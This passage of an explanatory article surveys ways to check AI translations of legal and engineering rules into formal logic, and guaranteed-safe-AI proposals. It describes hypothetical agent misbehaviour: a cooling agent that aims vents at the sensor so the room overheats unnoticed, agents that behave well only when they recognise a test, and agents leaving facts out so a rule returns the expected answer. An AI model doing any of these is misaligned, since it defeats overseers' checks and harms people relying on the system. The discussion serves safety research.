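| Traffic | GPT | Claude | 61.3% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude | Claude | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT | GPT | 67.1% | 78.9% |
| Wildlife | GPT | Claude | 67.1% | 94.7% |

GPT was poor at identifying which step had gone wrong. It picked step 1 in 83% of rounds for the traffic rules and 97% for the wildlife rules, and starting from scratch worked better than using its diagnoses. Most of the problem came from the prompt, which told the model to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. Without that instruction, GPT picked step 1 for only 9% of the traffic rules and 16% of the wildlife rules.

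A higher pass rate doesn't necessarily mean better formulas. As a separate test, the researchers had a small language model compare each original rule with the English from step 2, and counted "drift" if the two seemed unrelated or contradictory. Across all the repair methods, about 16% of the rules that passed showed drift, compared with 29% of those that failed. But in the four runs where one model did everything, repair raised the pass rate from 57% to 83% and lowered the share of all rules with drift only from 19.0% to 17.7%, going by the researchers' counts. Much of the repair probably removed false alarms, because Claude traced the failure to step 3 in more than half of its rounds, and redoing step 3 cannot change the first formula.

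The drift test is crude because it can fail a formula over an awkward paraphrase, even when the meaning hasn't changed. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed, and found a minor flaw in 1 of the 14 that passed and in 3 of the 11 that failed, but no serious errors. Flaws were more common among the formulas that failed, which fits the drift results, but the sample is tiny and most of the failures in it were false alarms.

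No repair method worked on twenty-six of the rules, which had four recurring problems. Some needed a term that the schema lacked, so steps 1 and 3 used different substitutes. Others nested "and" and "or" in ways that the two steps parsed differently. In rules with exceptions, step 2 sometimes restated the exception as a requirement, and step 3 then reversed its meaning. Finally, when a threshold depended on something else, as a speed limit might depend on the time of day, the model often left out the dependency.

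### How independent two translators are

Catching a condition that step 1 drops requires a second translator that works from the original rule. If one model omits the exception for ambulances and another keeps it, the solver finds the difference. This check doesn't show which formula is right, as comparison with a trusted reference would, and it misses any mistake that both models make.

Suppose two translators each get 10% of rules wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of rules. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for error rates p₁ and p₂, where ρ is the correlation between the errors:

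P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each translator is wrong 10% of the time, this comes to 1% + 9% × ρ. The last column of the table assumes the worst case, in which two wrong translations of a rule are always equivalent.

| Correlation | Both wrong | Share wrong when the translators agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

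The middle rows use measured values. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between pairs of models judging whether statements were true. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found 0.39 among nine models judging whether one sentence follows from another. Translators may do better than these figures suggest, because two wrong formulas can differ, and the solver would then detect the difference.

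Choosing models from different families helps only a little. In tests that read the models' internal activations instead of their answers, Gorbett and colleagues found that it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activations. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are also more likely to give the same answer when both are wrong.

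*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern for legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%), although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

An experiment on programming is closer to translation, because the programs had to follow an English specification. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 study in which people independently wrote programs to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Coding agents wrote the new programs, and 48 of the programs passed a preliminary test. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their errors were independent.

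Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many used the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), that circle has a radius of about 5, although a circle of radius 1 contains them all. Agents from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

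Translators can also share an error because they share an input. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four systems looked for debt limits in company filings. When all four reported a limit, other models that read the full filing found one in 138 of 140 cases. When all four reported none, those models found one in 16 of 220. In none of those 16 cases did the systems overlook a clause they had been given, so better reading alone would not have helped. Similarly, translators that share a schema can all drop the same exception if the schema lacks a term for it.

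Voting among formulas can also fail because the most common reading may be too weak. Acar and Goldweber describe a security rule that all methods of a web interface must have logging enabled. Of ten translations by one model, four accepted an interface with no methods configured. Three required at least one method and logging on every method, as Amazon intended. Voting would pick the weaker formula. In five of 20 cases where the translations disagreed, voting chose a formula that would let a violation through. When translations differ, showing someone a case they treat differently is safer than counting votes.

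### Expected and absurd consequences

A solver can also expose a wrong formula by deriving its consequences, without a second translation. Someone who reads the red-light rule would expect it to let an ambulance on a call through. To test this, the solver looks for a situation in which the formula holds and such an ambulance faces a red light without stopping. It finds one if the formula is correct but none if step 1 dropped the exception, so this test catches the error that the round-trip check misses.

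Another check is to look for consequences that nobody could have intended. If a translator renders "must stop" as "is stationary at every later time", the formula implies that a car that once meets a red light may never move again. A consistency check would not catch this error, and comparing two translations might not either, but anyone would reject the conclusion.

The people or models that write the tests have to come up with the right cases, preferably before they see the formula. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* describes a method in which a language model writes concrete examples of a problem's conditions and a solver checks them against the formal version. This takes little effort, but a model that left out the exception for ambulances when translating may also leave it out when writing examples.

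Another approach tests the translator instead of a particular translation. *FaithformBench* (2026) presents 12,784 steps from mathematical arguments, each with an altered version. If a translator turns an invalid altered step into something Lean can prove, it must have silently corrected the error. This finds some unfaithful translations without human labels. Models fine-tuned for formalisation often made such corrections, and those better at formalising correct arguments did so more often. General models did so much less. A similar test could work for rules. A tester could delete the exception for ambulances from the English rule, have the model translate the rule again, and check that the formula changes. If the model restores the exception from its knowledge of traffic law, its other translations may also contain rules that are not in the text.

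### Language models as judges

Without correct answers, the most common way to check a translation is to ask a language model whether the formula matches its source. This is quick and can catch errors that a solver cannot, such as a formula about the wrong kind of vehicle. Developers often use both a model and a solver. The system in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) runs automatic checks for contradictory and vacuous policies and has a model judge the meaning.

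Judges make a fair number of mistakes. In a test on mathematical statements, *ReForm* (2025) reports that the best model was right 85.8% of the time. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) reports that two open models each accepted about 9% of formal statements that the researchers had subtly altered to make them wrong. Current models are probably better, but the FormalScience project showed that two judges can differ widely on the same translations.

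A judge can miss errors when it sees too little of the source text. In an example from *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), a textbook exercise concerns vector spaces over either the real or the complex numbers, but its formal version covers only the complex ones. The exercise doesn't define its symbols, so a judge that sees it without the rest of the book may not notice that the real case is missing. Human annotators make the same kind of mistake. A judge of legal translations would also need the statute's definitions.

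Adding judges brings limited benefit. In one comparison in *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Gemini accepted 163 translations, including 127 of the 130 that GPT-5.2 accepted, so requiring both to approve was almost the same as using GPT-5.2 alone. Kohli estimates that n judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, this gives about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges in agreement would have been right 99.99% of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so part of the shortfall may reflect ambiguous questions.

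Narrower questions seem to help more. Acar and Goldweber have a solver arrange the candidate formulas from strictest to weakest. At each step towards a weaker formula, they ask a model only whether the extra cases that formula allows would still comply with the rule. This method never chose too weak a formula in the 20 disputed cases. When they asked the same model about each formula as a whole, it approved one that was too weak in five cases and rejected every candidate in another six. In a larger test of 152 statements, the step-by-step method chose too weak a formula at least three times, and possibly more, because the researchers inspected only the cases that the same model had flagged.

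Judges can also contradict themselves, which exposes some errors without an answer key. If a judge accepts both "this formula lets the ambulance through" and "this formula makes the ambulance stop", one answer must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs to calculate a minimum rate of shared error between two models. The method misses cases where both models are consistently wrong.

### Amazon's checks on chatbot answers

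Amazon offers a service called Automated Reasoning checks that combines several of these methods. A language model first translates a company's policy document into formal rules. When a chatbot answers a customer's question about the policy, three models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. If the three translations match, a solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules.

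An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, give the example of a park that offers pensioners a discount and sells cheap credits towards the entrance fee. A chatbot tells a pensioner that $35.40 is not enough to get in. She would pay $35.75 without credits, so the answer looks right, and two Claude models accepted it. But the solver finds that she could get in for $35.34 by using credits, even though they reduce her discount. The service therefore doesn't approve the answer and instead returns one case in which she can enter and one in which she can't.

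An and colleagues report "soundness" of 99.4%, meaning the share of all decisions in which the service did not approve an invalid answer. It approved 10 invalid answers in 1,689 decisions. But it approved only 179 answers in total, so 5.6% of its approvals were wrong, and it approved only 14.9% of the valid answers. A service that approved nothing would have perfect soundness. The researchers acknowledge this and report the other figures too. They chose the measure because companies want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval, and because an unapproved answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or to a member of staff.

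Their results also show what comparing translations achieved:

| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three matching translations | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Three model judges who all approve | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |

Requiring three matching translations removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, along with nearly half of the correct ones. The remaining approvals were only slightly more reliable than those of three model judges. One likely reason is that all three translations rely on the same formal version of the policy, which nobody had reviewed for this test. If that version lacks an exception, comparing translations of the answer cannot reveal the omission.

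For example, an airline's refund policy first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to let board. The automatic translation made the first rule absolute. A test question about a passenger refused boarding exposed the mistake, because one formal rule denied the refund and another granted it.

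After people spent several hours revising the rules, the service approved 20 of the 44 valid answers in a test set, up from 11, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. Only about a third of the test cases were held out during the revision, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new questions.

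## What authors and domain experts have to decide

When two translations of a rule disagree, rereading the rule sometimes shows which one is wrong, as when one translation of the red-light rule leaves out the exception for ambulances. In other cases, the text supports both formulas. An automatic check can find these disagreements but can't resolve them, because neither formula is right or wrong until someone with authority decides what the text means.

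The US tax code contains an example. When a company buys back a shareholder's shares, the payment counts as a sale if the buyback is "substantially disproportionate". This requires her percentage of the voting shares to fall below 80% of what it was, and a separate limitation requires it to end up below 50%. Another provision borrows the term without making clear whether the 50% limit comes with it. If b and a are her percentages before and after, the two readings are:

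- **Without the limit:** Disproportionate ↔ a < 0.8 × b
- **With the limit:** Disproportionate ↔ (a < 0.8 × b ∧ a < 50)

PLLab's *Formalizing the Code* (2018) considers a shareholder who owns 80 of a company's 100 shares and sells 50 back to the company. She then owns 30 of the remaining 50, or 60%. That is below 64% (80% of 80%) but above 50%, so the two formulas give opposite results. The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky calls this a problem of "definitional scope", according to Jotwell. She suggests that drafters formalise a bill before it passes, while they can still reword it.

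The type of text determines who can choose between readings. A paper's author can say what she meant, and the engineers responsible for a machine can rewrite its requirements. But a tax lawyer can only judge which reading a court would probably adopt.

### Asking a paper's author

Blanchet's PaperFormalizer has agents review a mathematical paper before they write any Lean. The author sees her paper on a web page, with the original wording in red, proposed changes in blue and a note explaining each problem in ordinary mathematical language. She can accept a change, decline it, ask for a different one or tell the agents they have misread her. Any repair that would substantially change a main result needs her approval.

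The agents ask the author about a reading only if the context doesn't settle it. Otherwise they choose the most plausible one and list it as a clarification, which the author can edit or remove. In the main test, on a paper about the effects of a treatment under extreme conditions, they settled 94 readings themselves and left four questions to the authors, including whether a certain constant may depend on the sample size.

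The agents also found that five of the paper's seven results did not hold as printed. One of these gives a formula for the treatment's average effect. In the agents' counterexample, the treatment has a large effect on the half of the population who received it but would have had almost none on the other half. The formula estimates the effect from those who received it, so it gives 3/2 when the true average is 3/4. The agents proposed keeping the formula and adding assumptions that exclude such cases, and the authors agreed. Another author might have kept the original assumptions and weakened the conclusion.

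After the repairs, all seven results had Lean proofs, in about 26,000 lines. The developers have reported results only for three of their own papers, and they do not say how many of the 94 readings the agents got right.

### Questions for engineers

*ClarifySTL* asks engineers questions before it translates a requirement into signal temporal logic. If a sentence seems ambiguous, a language model writes several formulas for it, translates each back into English and compares the results to work out what to ask.

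In one example, signal x₂ has to decrease for the next 30 seconds if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds. The system asks what value x₂ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds start, and the user says the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. The final formula is:

F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

This formula doesn't match the user's answers. G[0,30] refers to the first 30 seconds of the run, so if x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the formula restricts x₂ more than a minute too early and not at all after x₁ exceeds 0.2. It also requires x₂ to be below 0.5, but the question about the value was ambiguous, and the user may have meant a fall of 0.5. Users therefore still need to check the resulting formula after answering the questions.

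In the main test, ten people with at least three years' experience of signal temporal logic answered the system's questions, with three people assigned to each unclear requirement. A requirement took 3.7 rounds of questions on average, and the formulas from different people matched 87.2% of the time. The requirements came from generated datasets and none of these people had written them, so the figure measures how often informed readers choose the same meaning, not how often they choose the one an engineer intended.

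People also have to notice an ambiguity before they can ask about it. On one test set, ClarifySTL's detector correctly classified 93.1% of sentences as ambiguous or not, compared with 72.0% for three computer science students and 54.9% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had made the ambiguous sentences by rewriting clear ones, and the detector was trained on sentences made the same way, so it may do worse on sentences that engineers write.

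### Lawyers reviewing rules from the GDPR

In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026), AI agents formalise parts of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Human reviewers decide whether the formalisation is good or bad. They see a description of a situation that ends in a yes-or-no question, the formal rule, the facts taken from the description, and the answer that the rule and facts produce.

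Four agents scored each draft out of 100 for its scenario, form, logic and law. Drafts that averaged above 70 passed, so a draft could score 0 for law and still pass if it scored 100 for everything else. Of the 400 drafts that passed, people selected 120 that seemed clear. Six annotators sorted these into good and bad cases, and a legal expert reviewed their decisions.

Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many cases were good. No two annotators judged the same case, so there is no measure of agreement between them. Selecting clear cases also probably removed the ones experts would have disagreed about most. The project's main evidence is its examples of errors that the agents missed.

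In one example, a medical provider lawfully processes health data about a manufacturer's workers, and the manufacturer's personnel department asks for details such as anxiety scores. The formal rule treats the whole programme as a single unit, so it wrongly extends the legal exception for medical providers to the employer. In another example, the rule gives customers the right to transfer their data to a competitor only if their identity has been verified. This denies the right to a customer whose identity is still unconfirmed, whereas under the GDPR she has the right but may have to wait for the data.

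Here the experts were correcting mistakes rather than choosing between legitimate readings. They also had to check more than the final answers, because agents sometimes extracted no facts so that a rule would give the expected "no".

### Official choices in Direct File

Direct File was a US government program that let some taxpayers file their returns online for free. It took more than two years and $16 million to build, according to *Law And Order*. The IRS worked with its own lawyers to turn the tax code into plain questions that people could answer without looking anything up, according to the agency's *Direct File*. In *Direct File is open source*, the developer alexthemark describes a page that shows every screen with the wording the lawyers approved and the tax tests that each question affects.

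Lawsky has studied Direct File's published code. According to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Pittsburgh Tax Review Symposium* (2026), she considers Direct File an extraordinary accomplishment but argues that it formalises tax forms and informal guidance, not the statute and regulations. It also serves only one task, preparing returns. *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations* (Lawsky, 2024) considered a more ambitious kind of formalisation, which computers could run for many purposes.

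She also finds that the code reveals administrative choices that the forms leave implicit. People can dispute these choices more easily once they can see them. The lawyers' approval covers the wording on the screen, but it doesn't guarantee that the code behind a question is right, and a court could still reject the agency's reading of the statute.

### How often coders agree

The Australian copyright experiment, in which legally trained people separately encoded the same provisions, gives an idea of how much such choices vary. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) compares the experiment's results with those of a follow-up, in which eight students in Dhaka were trained in a particular method and then worked in two groups. The table gives the share of rules that matched. For the last column, researchers first removed differences of form by hand, for example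 by matching terms with the same meaning.

| Coders | Conditions | Matched as written | Matched after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three individuals | independent | 0% | 17% |
| Three individuals | after agreeing on key terms | 1% | 39% |
| Two groups | independent | 18% | 38% |
| Two groups | monitored by the researchers | 87% | 97% |

Many of the differences were harmless, such as splitting one rule into two or naming the same thing differently. Others could affect a case. For example, one coder treated "research or study" as a single term, while another separated the two, as an Australian court had done.

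The 97% agreement is weak evidence that experts would agree. The researchers were monitoring the work, and agreement fell to 38% when the same groups encoded other sections unsupervised. Two groups that follow the same method can also make the same mistake. The annotators of the non-disclosure agreements agreed in 81% of cases, more often than the unsupervised groups, but they only had to choose among three labels.

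### The cost of reading formal statements

An expert reviewing a formalisation can skip the proofs and read only the definitions and main statements, which many people hope will make review quick. Garg's agents gather these into a small set of files for each economics paper, but people had reviewed very few of the statements. The 20 optimisation papers that Bai and colleagues formalised contain 494 items, which would take one reader about 41 hours at five minutes each. That is still much faster than writing formal rules by hand. The 2025 copyright study mentions anecdotal reports that a proficient coder encodes four or five pages of legal text a day by hand, with a very high rate of burnout.

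When almost every statement is correct, even a conscientious reader may start to skim after the first few dozen. Only 21 of the 494 items were unfaithful, so someone who approved everything unread would be right 96% of the time. Project leaders could measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting known ones, as Catala's developers did in their test with law students.

Readers also need to know the library. PaperFormalizer displays each assumption of a Lean theorem beside the matching phrase in the paper and marks any that the paper doesn't state, which makes added assumptions easy to find. But *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) describes a lemma whose assumption matches one in the source and is wrong only because a library function returns an arbitrary default value in some cases. For example, Mathlib's usual function for the dimension of a space returns 0 when the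 dimension is infinite, so a theorem about spaces of "dimension at most 3" would include infinite-dimensional ones. A mathematician who didn't know about the default would probably approve it.

The timing of the review also affects how much work it takes. Armstrong has the author approve the key statements, then freezes them before the agents start on the proofs. The inverse problems project left the review until later, so its team didn't have to read statements that the agents went on to change or discard. Leaving statements unfrozen was less risky there because the project consists of many short chains of results, so a weakened statement affects few others.

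### Showing a formula to someone who cannot read it

Most lawyers and many engineers cannot read the formulas. The usual solution is to translate the formulas back into English. In the ClarifySTL tests, two annotators judged that GPT-4o's English versions kept the formula's meaning 95.2% of the time. The questions GPT-4o wrote also identified the real ambiguity more often when it compared English versions (94.6%) than when it compared the formulas directly (67.1%).

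An accurate English version can still be easy to misread. Suppose an engineer has to check the faulty formula from the ClarifySTL example, and wants x₂ to stay below 0.5 for 30 seconds from the moment x₁ first exceeds 0.2. She could see any of the following:

| What the engineer sees | What she is likely to conclude |
|---|---|
| "If x₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, x₂ stays below 0.5 from 0 to 30 seconds." | Correct, if she takes "0 to 30" to start when x₁ exceeds 0.2 |
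| A permitted run: x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, and x₂ is always below 0.5 | Correct |
| A permitted run: x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, and x₂ is 0.3 until then and 0.9 afterwards | Wrong, because x₂ should have stayed below 0.5 |
| A forbidden run: x₂ is 0.9 for the first 50 seconds and 0.3 afterwards, and x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds | Wrong, because nothing restricts x₂ before 100 seconds |

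Readers can see the error in the last two runs without knowing any logic, and a timeline would make the runs even easier to follow. The first run doesn't reveal the error because the formula gives the result the engineer intended. Software can find useful runs by comparing rival formulas, but only if at least one of them lacks the error. An English version covers the whole formula, including conditions that no run tests, so it makes sense to show it alongside the runs. None of these projects has tested which display helps engineers or lawyers find the most mistakes.

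Concrete cases also help experts choose between readings. A tax lawyer may not notice that a formula for "substantially disproportionate" lacks the 50% limit. But if she sees a case where a shareholder's stake falls from 80% to 60%, she can say whether the buyback should count as a sale, or that only a court can decide.

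## What a checked translation can contribute to proving an AI agent safe

Lawyers and engineers who approve a formal model usually want it to calculate a tax bill or expose a faulty design. Some AI safety researchers want to go further and use one to prove that an AI agent will not cause serious harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a powerful agent. Testers had examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. An agent might also behave well in a test only because it recognises the test.

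Their alternative, "guaranteed safe AI", has three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the agent's actions affect the world.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that proves the agent meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI agent controls the cooling of a server room and tries to save electricity. The specification requires the air to stay below 30°C. In the world model, the air warms by at most 0.02°C a second, full cooling stops the rise within 60 seconds, and a sensor takes a reading every 10 seconds, accurate to within 0.3°C. The agent can set the cooling however it chooses until a reading reaches 28.3°C, when a simple program takes over and switches on full cooling.

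The proof is short. If the last reading was below 28.3°C, the air was below 28.6°C. It can warm by at most 0.2°C before the next reading and another 1.2°C before full cooling takes effect, so it stays below 30°C. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works, so the agent could be a neural network that nobody understands.

### Where translation would enter

The facts about the server room start out in manuals and engineers' notes, and someone has to turn them into formulas. Dalrymple and colleagues see a role for language models in all three components. Language models could write the specification, and they could write the world model as a program that includes probabilities, which experts could then audit. On a scale from 0 to 7 for how much safety a specification would provide, AI assembles a level 5 specification from parts that people have audited, and a level 7 specification covers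 everything people might want in every context.

For the verifier, they propose training a translator and a prover together on the literature of mathematics and computer science. A translation would count as correct if the prover could prove it and it was as useful as the original statement for proving other results. This might work for theorems, because they have many logical connections to one another. It would not help check the server room's warming rate, because a wrong rate, like a wrong tax threshold, can be consistent with everything else.

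Another example from Dalrymple and colleagues is replacing old, insecure software. A model would infer from the existing code what the software was meant to do, and an agent would write a new version and prove it correct. But the old code contains bugs, so the translator has to decide which behaviour was intended. They therefore include consulting the people who rely on the software.

### How errors in the model limit the guarantee

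Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most one in a million if the world model and specification are right, and that there is a 1% chance that they are wrong in some way that matters. The proof tells us nothing about what happens in that case, so the guarantee has to allow for certain harm:

P(harm) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The guaranteed limit is therefore about 1%, some 10,000 times the figure in the proof. A stronger proof would hardly change it:

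| Limit in the proof | Chance that the model is wrong | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1.0001% |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1.0000001% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.1001% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.0002% |

The real risk could be much lower than 1%. If a wrong model led to harm only once in a thousand times, the total risk would be about 11 in a million. But that would be an estimate, because nobody has proved that rate.

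Even a 1% chance of any translation error in a world model would be hard to achieve. If the model rested on 100 translated assumptions with independent errors, each would need a 99.99% chance of being right. In the 20 optimisation papers that agents formalised in Lean, experts judged about 4% of the statements unfaithful. Many of those errors might not affect safety, but it would be hard to show by testing that the ones that do are rare enough. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in a million would take about three million randomly chosen cases, all passing.

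The problem gets worse over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps justifies a confidence of only (1 − ε)ⁿ. At one step per second, with an ε of one in a million, confidence falls to 92% after a day and 7% after 30 days. They suggest approving an agent for a limited period and then verifying it again. This helps only if someone also checks the model against what happened, because otherwise 30 one-day approvals carry the same total risk as one 30-day approval.

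### Agents that search for gaps

How often a wrong model leads to harm depends on the agent. Suppose the agent in the server room can also aim the air vents. In every past log, the sensor is within 0.3°C of the air temperature, because no earlier controller pointed cold air at it. An agent looking for the easiest way to keep the readings below 28.3°C may learn to cool the sensor and little else. The room then overheats and the emergency program never starts. The proof is still valid, but the agent has made one of the proof's assumptions false.

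Suppose one in 100,000 vent settings has this effect. A thousand tests with random settings would have a 1% chance of including one. An agent that compares a million settings has a 99.995% chance of finding one, and it will choose that setting because it saves the most electricity. The agent would then regularly use a setting that ordinary use would almost never reach.

Dalrymple and colleagues connect this problem with Goodhart's law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if the agent is good at planning. They also want specifications that an agent can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep seeking a higher score. An agent can completely satisfy the 30°C limit, whereas the goal of saving electricity has no point at which it is fully met.

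The same kind of search can help the defenders. AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them and look for cases in which two candidates differ. An attacking program that tried a million vent settings before the agent started work would almost certainly hit the gap too, but it would need a second thermometer or a better simulation to detect the overheated room, because every setting looks safe in the flawed model.

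### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world in symbols accurately enough for strong guarantees. Engineers verified some of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

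Biology is harder still. Dickson writes that predicting exactly what a new virus would do would require simulating a human body of 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the task to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

One reader replied to Dickson that the actual proposals are narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues do suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which might require only checking against a list of forbidden sequences. But they also suggest an agent that keeps the risk of harmful uses below a set limit for any given sequence. Dickson's objection is a strong one to this second proposal, though it has little force against the first.

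Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection in general terms, arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI system can predict the world well enough to carry out a dangerous plan, an adequate world model must be possible. This second argument is less convincing, because carrying out a plan requires accurate predictions only about the effects of the actions in it, while a guarantee has to cover every action the agent could take.

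A more practical reply is to use cautious models. A cautious world model allows for everything a pedestrian could do instead of predicting what she will do, and the verifier then has to prove the car safe in every case. As a result, the car may have to drive very slowly. Suppose a pedestrian who can move at 3 metres per second is standing 2 metres from the car's path. If the car brakes instantly at 8 metres per second squared, it is guaranteed to stop before she steps in front of it only if it is travelling at no more than 19 km/h.

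Monitoring can catch some of the remaining errors. If the server room warms by 0.03°C a second because someone has installed more servers, a program can detect that the model no longer holds and hand control to a simpler backup system. Dalrymple and colleagues stress the need for a backup because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. The monitor also needs its own sensor, placed where air from the vents can't reach it.

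Dickson doubted that AI would help much with modelling before it surpassed human experts. That was too pessimistic for software, where agents now write formal models of databases and use them to find real bugs. But those agents can read the database's entire source code, and nobody has the equivalent for a human body. In the discussion of Dickson's post, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied that engineers should design new systems to be easy to verify instead of trying to verify existing ones. Engineers can do this for a lock or a computer chip, but they can't redesign the people who use them.

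### The problem of defining harm

Even with a perfect world model, someone would have to define which outcomes count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. They consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to determine what the chatbot believes.

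Even in pure software, where every part has an exact description, specifying what a program should do is much easier than proving that it won't cause damage elsewhere. Another participant in the discussion of Dickson's post asks how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. The proof would have to cover every system the program might contact.

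One option is to specify something stricter than the absence of harm. For example, a program that cannot contact any outside server cannot trigger a bug in one. A rule against such contact is easy to translate and check, but it also prevents much of what people want agents to do.

### ARIA's move from power grids to software

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple founded the programme in 2024. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would let other systems act only with proofs of safety, and to try it on energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams working on such applications.

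The programme has since changed a great deal. In November 2025, ARIA dropped an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he expected general models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then cancelled the second phase of work on physical applications. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, on problems from containing AI agents to protecting Android devices. Some of the original work continues, including models of pharmaceutical supply chains and an Oxford project on certifying AI agents.

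ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to model physical systems. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan published in May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. But the programme ends in 2027, and it will now produce less evidence about the physical world than its founders intended.

Cybersecurity suits formal methods because attackers who work only through a network must exploit the behaviour of code, which a proof can constrain. In its 2026 call for proposals, ARIA estimates that such attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime. Most of the rest involves deceiving people or tampering with suppliers. ARIA also accepts that specifications and lists of threats may be incomplete. In the planned eight-week cycle, teams spend six weeks building and verifying a system, then an independent team spends a week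 trying to break into it.

A small program can check AI-written proofs, but it can't check whether an AI-written specification is right. Ammann recognises that as agents take over writing the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the programme is funding tools to help people examine these. She also notes that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them, which was another of Dickson's objections.

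Other work in 2026 treats proof as one safeguard among several. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes formal verification among the evidence a developer can offer, and judges it partly by how closely the verified model matches the real system. In August, participants in a workshop at Idaho National Laboratory considered formal methods as a way to set firm limits on AI in critical infrastructure.

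### A cooling controller and a legal assistant

The case for a proof is much stronger for the server room than for an assistant that sends emails, signs contracts and spends money under a general instruction to obey the law:

| | Cooling controller | Legal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| World model | a few rates and delays | how people, companies and courts will respond |
| Specification | the air stays below 30°C | the assistant breaks no law |
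| What models can translate today | nearly all the requirements | spending limits, access rights, deadlines, tax calculations |
| How to test the translation | logs, trials with extra heat, searches for gaps | worked cases for each of those rules |
| What people still have to judge | whether the equipment matches the model | open-textured terms such as "reasonable", and effects on other people |

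An engineer could review every assumption about the server room in an afternoon and test the most important ones by heating the room on purpose. The resulting guarantee would be useful as long as the agent could not interfere with the sensor.

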